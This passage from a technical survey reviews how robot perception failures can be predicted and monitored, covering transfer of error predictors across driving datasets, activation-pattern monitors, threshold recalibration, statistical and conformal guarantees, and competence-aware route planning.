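Pooled statistics had scored 0.77 to 0.90 when the training and test images came from the same dataset, but scored only 0.53 to 0.67 when they came from different ones. The best predictor in the original tests, which used pruned activations from YOLOv8 on KITTI, fell from 0.920 to 0.516 on BDD. The predictor that used all the activations missed more than 90% of the errors in three tests and none in the other three, so it evidently classified almost every frame in a given test the same way. A new threshold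 would not have made it useful, because its ranking of frames was also close to chance or worse.

For FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the paper seems to have swapped the results for the two directions in every column except the one for pruned activations. For example, it reports that the pooled-statistics predictors missed 2.04% and 13.08% of the errors on BDD. These percentages match 2 of 98 and 14 of 107, and the paper's other results imply that the KITTI test set had 98 error frames for FCOS and 107 for Faster R-CNN. With the directions corrected, pooled statistics did best in all six tests, which agrees with the paper's conclusion that only this method kept some of its ability to detect errors.

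The matching counts also suggest that these KITTI tests used the detector trained on KITTI, because a detector trained on BDD would have made a different number of errors. If so, each predictor was tested on the activations of a different network from the one it was trained on. That could explain why some scores were well below 0.5, and why Rahman and colleagues, who kept the same detector throughout, got much better results. Predicting errors is easier when a robot keeps the same detector in a new city than it was in the tests in the table.

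Yatbaz and colleagues left out the predictor that used hand-made image and output features, which had performed poorly on the original datasets. The test therefore doesn't show whether image-based predictors transfer better than activation-based ones.

### False alarms on a race track

A monitor can raise false alarms even in the place where it was trained. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a vehicle on a laboratory race track, steered by a network that turned camera images into waypoints. The monitor stored the network's on/off patterns for the training images and raised an alarm at any new pattern. Such monitors had worked on standard image collections, but on the track they gave many false alarms. Cheng attributes these to factors such as tiny changes in the light during the day.

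Cheng solved this by calculating how far each neuron's value could move if the training image, or the features in an early layer, changed by up to a set amount Δ. If a neuron's value is 0.2 but could range from −0.1 to 0.5, the new monitor accepts the neuron as either on or off. This guarantees that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training example.

This reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor still detected about the same share of the unusual scenes that Cheng had set up, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. At 30 frames a second, 0.125% is still one false alarm every 27 seconds on average. A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a monitor is useful, since some other monitors gave no false alarms but hardly ever gave warnings either. The experiment tested whether the monitor noticed unusual scenes, not whether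 it noticed wrong waypoints.

Some newer weather tests have the same limitation. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) sorts real driving images into clear weather and strong fog, snow or rain, and treats the bad-weather images as unfamiliar. A monitor could do well by recognising fog, even on frames where the detector found every car. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) comes closer to failure prediction. It provides simulated aerial images with effects such as rain, snow and dust, and error-detection rules that reduce the detectors' loss of precision. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that its monitors caught unfamiliar scenes and disagreements between perception models on an automated vehicle, but the evaluation was only qualitative and did not cover the switch to a backup system.

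### Relearning and recalibrating

A robot that keeps labelling its own errors can adapt to both kinds of change, because it records what its perception system gets wrong in the new place. This assumes that the reference it uses to identify errors works there. IVOA's depth camera, for instance, would be of little use in direct sunlight. The robot also has to make some errors before it can learn from them, so it may need supervision or a lower speed on its first drives.

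Recalibration is quicker but assumes the ranking still holds. In the example with normal curves, an engineer could collect frames on which the perception system was right and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. With 100 independent frames, the new false-alarm rate would usually be between about 3% and 7%. Successive video frames are far from independent, so the sample should come from many parts of the building.

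In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) recalibrated the YOLOv8 detector's own confidence threshold instead of training a failure predictor. Their method picks the highest threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects in a calibration set at or below 20%, after a small correction for the size of the set.

On the DAWN collection of bad-weather photographs, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate just under the 20% limit in every condition, with an average of 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. On BDD, a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. New thresholds set on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. Recalibration couldn't make the detector's confidence any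 better at separating real objects from false ones in the dark.

Separate thresholds also require the car to know the current conditions, and the researchers' camera-based weather classifiers could not reliably identify fog. They therefore trained a model on BDD that estimates, without a weather label, the probability that each detection is real. On new BDD images, its probabilities were off by an average of 0.11 percentage points. In DAWN's fog images, however, 17% of the detections to which it assigned a probability of about 9% were real.

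### Uncertainty about the predictor

A failure predictor can also estimate its own uncertainty, as IVOA's did when it set aside patches on which its repeated predictions varied. *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection* (Humt, Lee and Triebel, 2020) describes a way to add such an estimate to a network after training. The method replaces each trained weight with a range of plausible values, which is narrower the more a small change to the weight increases the training error. It then samples from these ranges to produce many slightly different networks and averages their predictions.

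With 30 sampled networks, the gap between confidence and accuracy on a collection of small photographs fell from 4.57% to as little as 0.17%, and accuracy rose slightly. The networks were ordinary image classifiers, tested on the same kind of photographs they were trained on, so the result does not show that a failure predictor would become uncertain in a new building.

The approach assumes that the sampled networks will disagree about unfamiliar images. Separately trained networks don't always do so. For example, the indoor depth ensemble underestimated its errors outdoors. The approach also doesn't help with the tilted camera, because the networks were trained on many images of the office and can all make the same outdated prediction.

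### What statistical guarantees assume

Some methods come with a mathematical limit on the error rate in places the robot has never visited. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, derived one for predictors of a control policy's failures, such as a drone hitting an obstacle. Training produces a probability distribution over predictors, from which the robot draws one to use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

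expected error in new environments ≤ average error in training environments + √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N],

where N is the number of training environments and KL measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. The starting point has to come from separate data. If KL is 0 and δ is 1%, the added term is 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 environments and 19.5 points for 100. Each environment counts once, however many images the robot records there.

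Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated obstacle courses to set the starting point and another 10,000 to calculate the limit. An alarm made the drone stop and land.

| Drone test | Runs that fail without alarms | Limit on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

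In the real flights, the predictor caught all 11 failures, and its only errors were three false alarms. However, a computer generated the drone's depth images from obstacle positions measured by a motion-capture system, so the images did not contain the errors a real camera makes when estimating depth.

In a second experiment, a robot arm with a real camera picked up mugs. For one of the arm's policies, the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 trials (13.3%), slightly above the limit of 13.0%. Such a small difference could easily be chance. The limit also strictly applies only to environments drawn at random from the same source as the training environments, which were simulated.

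An upper limit on a predictor's overall error rate, like plain accuracy, is uninformative when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues therefore derived separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, but these require enough examples of both failures and successes.

Conformal prediction also provides guarantees, and it works with any perception system. It records an error score in each of N calibration environments and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the next environment comes from the same source, its score will be no higher than the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, with probability at least 1 − ε. With 400 environments and ε = 15%, the bound is the 341st score.

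In *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), Dixit, Mei and colleagues applied this to an obstacle detector that draws boxes around chairs. A room's score is the smallest margin that, added to every side of the detected boxes, covers all the chairs in view from every position the robot might take. The score has to account for every position because a larger margin changes the robot's route, and so the angles from which it views the chairs. They also used a stricter cutoff in the sorted list, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

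An 85% guarantee required a margin of 0.73 m on each side, so a chair half a metre wide would block a space almost 2 m wide. The robot can shrink the blocked area as it sees the chair from more angles. In 30 real room layouts, a four-legged robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials. A version that averaged over viewpoints instead of using the worst one had a margin of 0.02 m and hit a chair in half of its trials.

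The method assumes that obstacles stand still and that the calibration rooms are representative of later ones. It also adds the same margin in every room, so it doesn't identify the images where the detector is likely to fail. Engineers could add that information with a failure predictor by calibrating the ratio of actual to predicted error, so that images with a higher predicted error would get a larger margin.

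*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) notes that such guarantees are difficult with robot data because successive observations depend on each other, conditions change, and correct answers are only sometimes available. To handle changing conditions, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (*When Environments Shift*, 2026) use a robust version with a larger margin that covers every environment within a set statistical distance of the calibration data. To keep the margin from becoming too large, they measure a condition such as traffic density and generate synthetic calibration data to match. They tested the method on forecasts of how other agents move, not on vision. The method requires an upper limit on how different the new environment can be, which a robot entering an unknown building may not have.

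### Planning routes around likely failures

The method in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* lets a robot use its failure predictor to choose routes through a new building. Before the robot arrives, it learns which visual features tend to cause perception errors in any environment. As it drives through the building, it estimates how likely those errors are to stop it on each section of the map.

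The first stage uses a predictor much like IVOA's, trained with labels from a depth camera. It flags patches of the image where the stereo system has more than a 50% chance of a depth error. Many of these errors are harmless. For example, a mistake high on a wall does not affect driving. A second model therefore estimates the probability of two kinds of navigation failure: catastrophic failures, such as collisions, which end the task, and non-catastrophic failures, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there, which require help from a person or a backup sensor.

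This second model has two networks. One receives the whole image with everything except the flagged patches blanked out, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training building. The other processes the patches one at a time. The model predicts a failure only if both networks detect signs of one. It was trained on the patches recorded shortly before a person had to intervene.

The robot combines evidence from repeated trips with Bayes' rule. For each section of the map,

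lₜ = ln[pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] + lₜ₋₁ − l₀,

where pₜ is the failure probability predicted from the latest images, lₜ is the logarithm of the updated odds of failure, and l₀ is its starting value. Suppose every section starts with a 1% risk and the images from one corridor give a prediction of 30%. The estimate rises to 30% after the first trip and, if the second trip gives the same prediction, to 95%. The jump is so large because the rule treats the two trips as independent evidence. If both predictions come from the same misleading patch of wall, 95% is far too high.

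The planner then picks the route with the lowest expected time, including time to recover from failures. A 60-second corridor with a 10% risk of a ten-minute delay has an expected time of 120 seconds. A 90-second corridor with a 1% risk of the same delay has an expected time of 96 seconds, so the planner would choose the second corridor.

The researchers compared this method with a planner that counts past failures on each section of the map, much like the location-specific records used for pedestrian detection. They tested the method in simulated cities different from those used for training, then did the same with real indoor sites. The real tests took place in a 60 m² maze and on a building floor of more than 400 m². The last two columns cover both kinds of failure.

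| Test | Tasks | Completed with prediction | Completed with failure counts | Failures avoided with prediction | Failures avoided with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |
| Real maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Real building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

In the simulated city, the robot failed 3 times when it planned with predictions and 17 times when it planned with counts of past failures. Counts can steer the robot away from a glass wall only after a failure has occurred there. The predictions caused few long detours. The robot took between 2% less and 4% more time on average than it did with a planner that knew the true failure probabilities, counting only tasks that both planners completed.

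These results are good evidence that a failure predictor can be useful in a building it was not trained in, although the robot and its cameras stayed the same. But the real-world tests were small. Even if the 17 avoided failures were independent, a method that missed 16% of failures would avoid all 17 about 5% of the time. In the simulated city, the model correctly predicted more than 70% of each kind of failure, and most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples.

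The researchers also trained a single network to predict navigation failures directly from the full image. It did about as well as the two-stage method in the simulated city used for training, but much worse in the new one. They attribute the difference to the perception-error features, which make the task easier to learn from a few failures. The two-stage method also had more training data, because it learned from the depth camera's labels as well as from the interventions. Pretraining the direct network on the same depth-error labels would show how much of the improvement came from splitting the task in two.
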